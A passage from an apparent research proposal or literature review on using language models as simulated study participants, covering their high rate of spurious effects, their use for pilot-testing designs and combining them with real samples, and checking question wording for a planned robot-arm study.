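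Simulated participants also tend to show effects that real people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to repeat 156 experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures held for one model, a study using it would find a benefit from maps about equally often whether or not there was one.

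Hullman and colleagues see two better uses. Researchers can simulate a study to find problems with its design before running it with people. They can also combine a sample of real answers with a larger number of simulated ones, using the real answers to correct errors in the simulated ones. Under explicit assumptions, combining them gives more precise results for the same money. The gain depends on how well the model imitates people, and the study still needs real participants. *ConSim* (2025), which used language models to compare explanations on a large scale, likewise says that these models do not replace studies with real people.

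In the proposed study, simulated people would be most useful for checking the wording of the questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates a cohort of 50 simulated people with different backgrounds and lets researchers read their reasoning to see whether they all understood a question in the same way. The question "Would you let this arm work at a table where other people arrange the objects?" could easily fail this check. Some people might answer a different question, such as whether the arm could hurt somebody, and reject a sound policy for a reason unrelated to the map.
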